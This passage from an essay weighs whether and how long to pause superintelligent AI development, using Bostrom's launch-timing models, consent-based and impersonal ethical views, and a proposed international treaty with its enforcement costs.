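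In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow safety work favour an early launch, because fast work is soon done and slow work isn't worth waiting for. If safety work achieves nothing, the basic model recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk, but never launching at 99%. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the highest risk at which the model recommends launching drops to about 44%. So even a person-affecting view can favour a permanent ban if the risk is high and nobody can reduce it.

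The model also treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. A reader of Bostrom's paper objects that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If that is a serious possibility and safety work can make it less likely, people should wait longer.

In a later model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and its chance of failing each safety test equals its risk at the time. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. That resembles a halt until scientists agree that the system is safe, but the standard of proof is much lower. Bostrom says his tests usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A system could pass every test and still pose a danger that, under the rights standard,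 nobody may impose without consent.

### Counting people who may never exist

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea that extinction deserves extraordinary weight to Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom points out that stars are burning out while nobody uses their energy. By his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

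He nevertheless concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept even a very long delay in return for a small cut in extinction risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of humanity's potential future, while extinction would lose all of it. If that future would last a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or 10 million years. He adds that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, since those people will die if the technology comes late.

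An impersonal view doesn't recommend waiting for millions of years, however, because something else might kill everyone first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), by D. Binder, weighs the risk of launching against the dangers that build up during a delay. The best risk at launch is *b*/(*b* + *k*), almost the same formula as before, but with the yearly chance *b* that some other disaster ends humanity in place of the death rate. If *b* is one in 2,000 and *k* is 0.1, the best risk at launch is about 0.5%. Reaching that level from a starting risk of 50% takes about 46 years.

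Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity if the other dangers were larger or safety work slower. He also noted that selfish people should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so safer methods might simply make them willing to launch sooner.

The impersonal view and the constraint both rule out the race and a launch at a 5% risk after a one-year pause, but for different reasons, and they conflict in other cases. Suppose every adult on Earth understood the odds and voted to launch at a 19% risk, hoping to live for centuries. The constraint would permit this, at least if parents may accept the risk for their children. On the impersonal view it would be a terrible mistake, because 46 years of safety work could have made humanity's future almost certain, and the people who would have lived in that future have no vote.

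The standards also conflict in the other direction. If the risk had fallen to 0.5%, an impersonal consequentialist should launch despite 40 million expected deaths, even if nearly everybody objected. Some people, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, would welcome machines replacing humanity. On an impersonal view, it could be good to replace eight billion people with a larger number of happier machines. Under the constraint, killing the eight billion without their agreement would be wrong however happy the machines were.

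Many people find the impersonal view's numbers hard to take seriously. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objects to giving everybody alive today almost no weight because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. Another replies that ignoring the future is at least as strange. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives out a happy life. Nearly anyone would call this a catastrophe, but a strictly person-affecting view finds little wrong with it unless it counts living people's wish for descendants. He adds that if earlier generations had thought this way, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

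Bostrom answers that he treats the person-affecting view as one element worth studying on its own, not as the whole truth. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but even a small concern for the future changes the result a lot. A third reader recalculated the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50%, using Bostrom's death rate, that sacrifice justifies waiting about 20 years to launch instead of nine and a half, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

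### Does a pause impose risks too?

If nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent, the same rule might seem to forbid a pause. Nobody has asked the sick whether they accept one, and it could also go wrong in ways that endanger everyone. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying the benefits. They fall into roughly three groups:

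- A campaign could backfire even if no pause follows. If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster happens, people may stop listening to warnings. The campaign could turn some supporters violent, unite the industry against safety researchers, or draw rival governments' attention to how valuable the technology is.
- Governments could pause too early or too narrowly. The public might decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. Officials could demand paperwork that makes nobody safer. Development might move to less careful countries, or into armies if governments exempt national security.
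- Even a worldwide pause could cause a recession, tempt countries to cheat, and leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have removed. It could leave behind a powerful system of surveillance. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and nobody has had time to adapt. Or the pause might never end.

Bostrom also mentions a possible benefit, which is that governments might fund more safety work as an alternative to pausing.

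One reader of Bostrom's paper calls most of this list strawmen, and says a pause in 2023 might have come too early but one in 2026 probably wouldn't. His point about timing is reasonable, given the break-ins of 2026. Most of the arguments in the second group also favor designing a pause well over not having one. But the leap at the end of a pause is a real danger. The limits on research and chips that Scher and colleagues propose should reduce it.

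The constraint applies to a pause that its makers expect to increase the risk of extinction. A defender of the constraint can say that such a leap in ability would kill people only if a developer later launched a dangerous system, and that the developer would be the one who needed their permission. But governments that can foresee that cheating is likely share the blame, just as an official who locks a factory's fire exits to keep out thieves shares the blame with whoever starts a fire. This is a reason to check whether a particular pause would increase the risk, but it gives companies no right to launch in the meantime.

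The dangers of a treaty can also change its place in the ranking. In the example, the treaty gives humanity about a 98% chance of a very long future, compared with 95% for the short pause and 90% for the race. But the treaty might become a permanent ban or a world tyranny that wastes that future. If the chance of this is above about 3%, the short pause is better than the treaty on an impersonal view, and if it is above about 8%, even the race is better. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, but 3% isn't outlandish.

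### What it takes to enforce a halt

A country can't carry out a 20-year halt alone. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without making anyone else comply, somebody else would reach the same point, probably within a couple of years. Anyone who wants the halt to last therefore has to accept much of the treaty.

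Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that the leaders are only a few months ahead, if that, so such a pause might not last even the year in the example. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

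The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it. Intelligence agencies and police would use power consumption records, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would interview researchers to check that they weren't working on forbidden problems. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

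This is a lot of force to use in the name of consent. The two governments at the top represent less than a quarter of humanity, and one of them doesn't let its people choose their government. If "disrupt" came to mean sabotaging or bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, the coalition would be risking a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to it. A supporter of the constraint would have to oppose such enforcement or argue that those people may be endangered to protect everyone, which sounds much like the companies' own argument.

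A reader commenting on an article in the online magazine Persuasion wrote that attempts to stop anyone from gaining ultimate power often create an ultimate authority somewhere else. Another reader compared this to two men arguing over which of them gets to set off a nuclear bomb that would kill them both. The comparison is fair if superintelligence would kill everyone whoever controlled it, but less fair if the risk is 1% and the authority is permanent. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think it is smaller than the risk on the present course.

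Sanctions and inspections, which governments already use to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, are easier to defend than bombs. A country that builds a dangerous AI threatens its neighbours' lives as well as its own people's. People may use some force, in proportion to the danger, against someone who endangers them, as the woman in the revolver case could. But a right to self-defence against a 10% risk doesn't include killing bystanders.

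### Can a pause be undone?

Critics charge that supporters of a pause impose risks too. Supporters can reply that governments can lift a pause next year if it turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can undo extinction. Scher and colleagues call misaligned superintelligence an irreversible threat and describe their treaty as a way to postpone the technology.

A pause leaves humanity another chance to launch, but some people will die before it ends. A patient who dies in the fifth year of a pause loses her life just as she would in a failed launch. Since the constraint is supposed to protect each person, its supporters can't answer her by saying that humanity will have another chance. They can say that a pause keeps a later decision possible. If people vote to launch in ten years, those still alive can have their way, but if a launch kills everyone, nobody will ever decide anything again. So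 someone who cares about consent has a reason to prefer the pause without adding up lives, though that reason weakens if the pause becomes hard to lift.

Another reply is that governments, unlike companies, have the authority to forbid dangerous activities without asking each citizen. They ban private nuclear weapons and close unsafe factories, even though workers lose their jobs and customers lose the products. If a prohibition needed everyone's agreement, anyone who wanted to do something dangerous could veto the law against it. Launching and pausing also can't both require unanimity, because then every choice would be wrong.

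This explains why a pause needs less permission than a launch. But by the same reasoning, if a legislature may make a sick minority wait for a cure, perhaps it may also make an unwilling minority accept a launch. Supporters of a pause who appeal to a government's authority need another reason why that authority covers only making people wait. One possible reason is that forbidding a dangerous technology leaves people facing illnesses they already had, whereas permitting a launch exposes them to a new way of dying, though this won't persuade someone who is about to die of her illness.

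Whoever imposes a pause must also have legitimate authority over those it binds. The United States has a much better claim to bind American companies by law than two governments have to bind Kenya by treaty. A treaty would be easier to defend if other countries could join as equals, their parliaments voted on it, and it expired every ten years unless its members renewed it. Regular expiry would give sick people regular chances to argue for a launch and make it harder for an emergency measure to become permanent by default.

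Renewal votes might not be enough to prevent that. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to go in but stands at the water's edge, feels the cold and thinks "not today". Most voters at any given time will be fairly healthy and have decades left, so they may prefer to wait. By the time they are old, a younger majority will have the same reason to postpone again.
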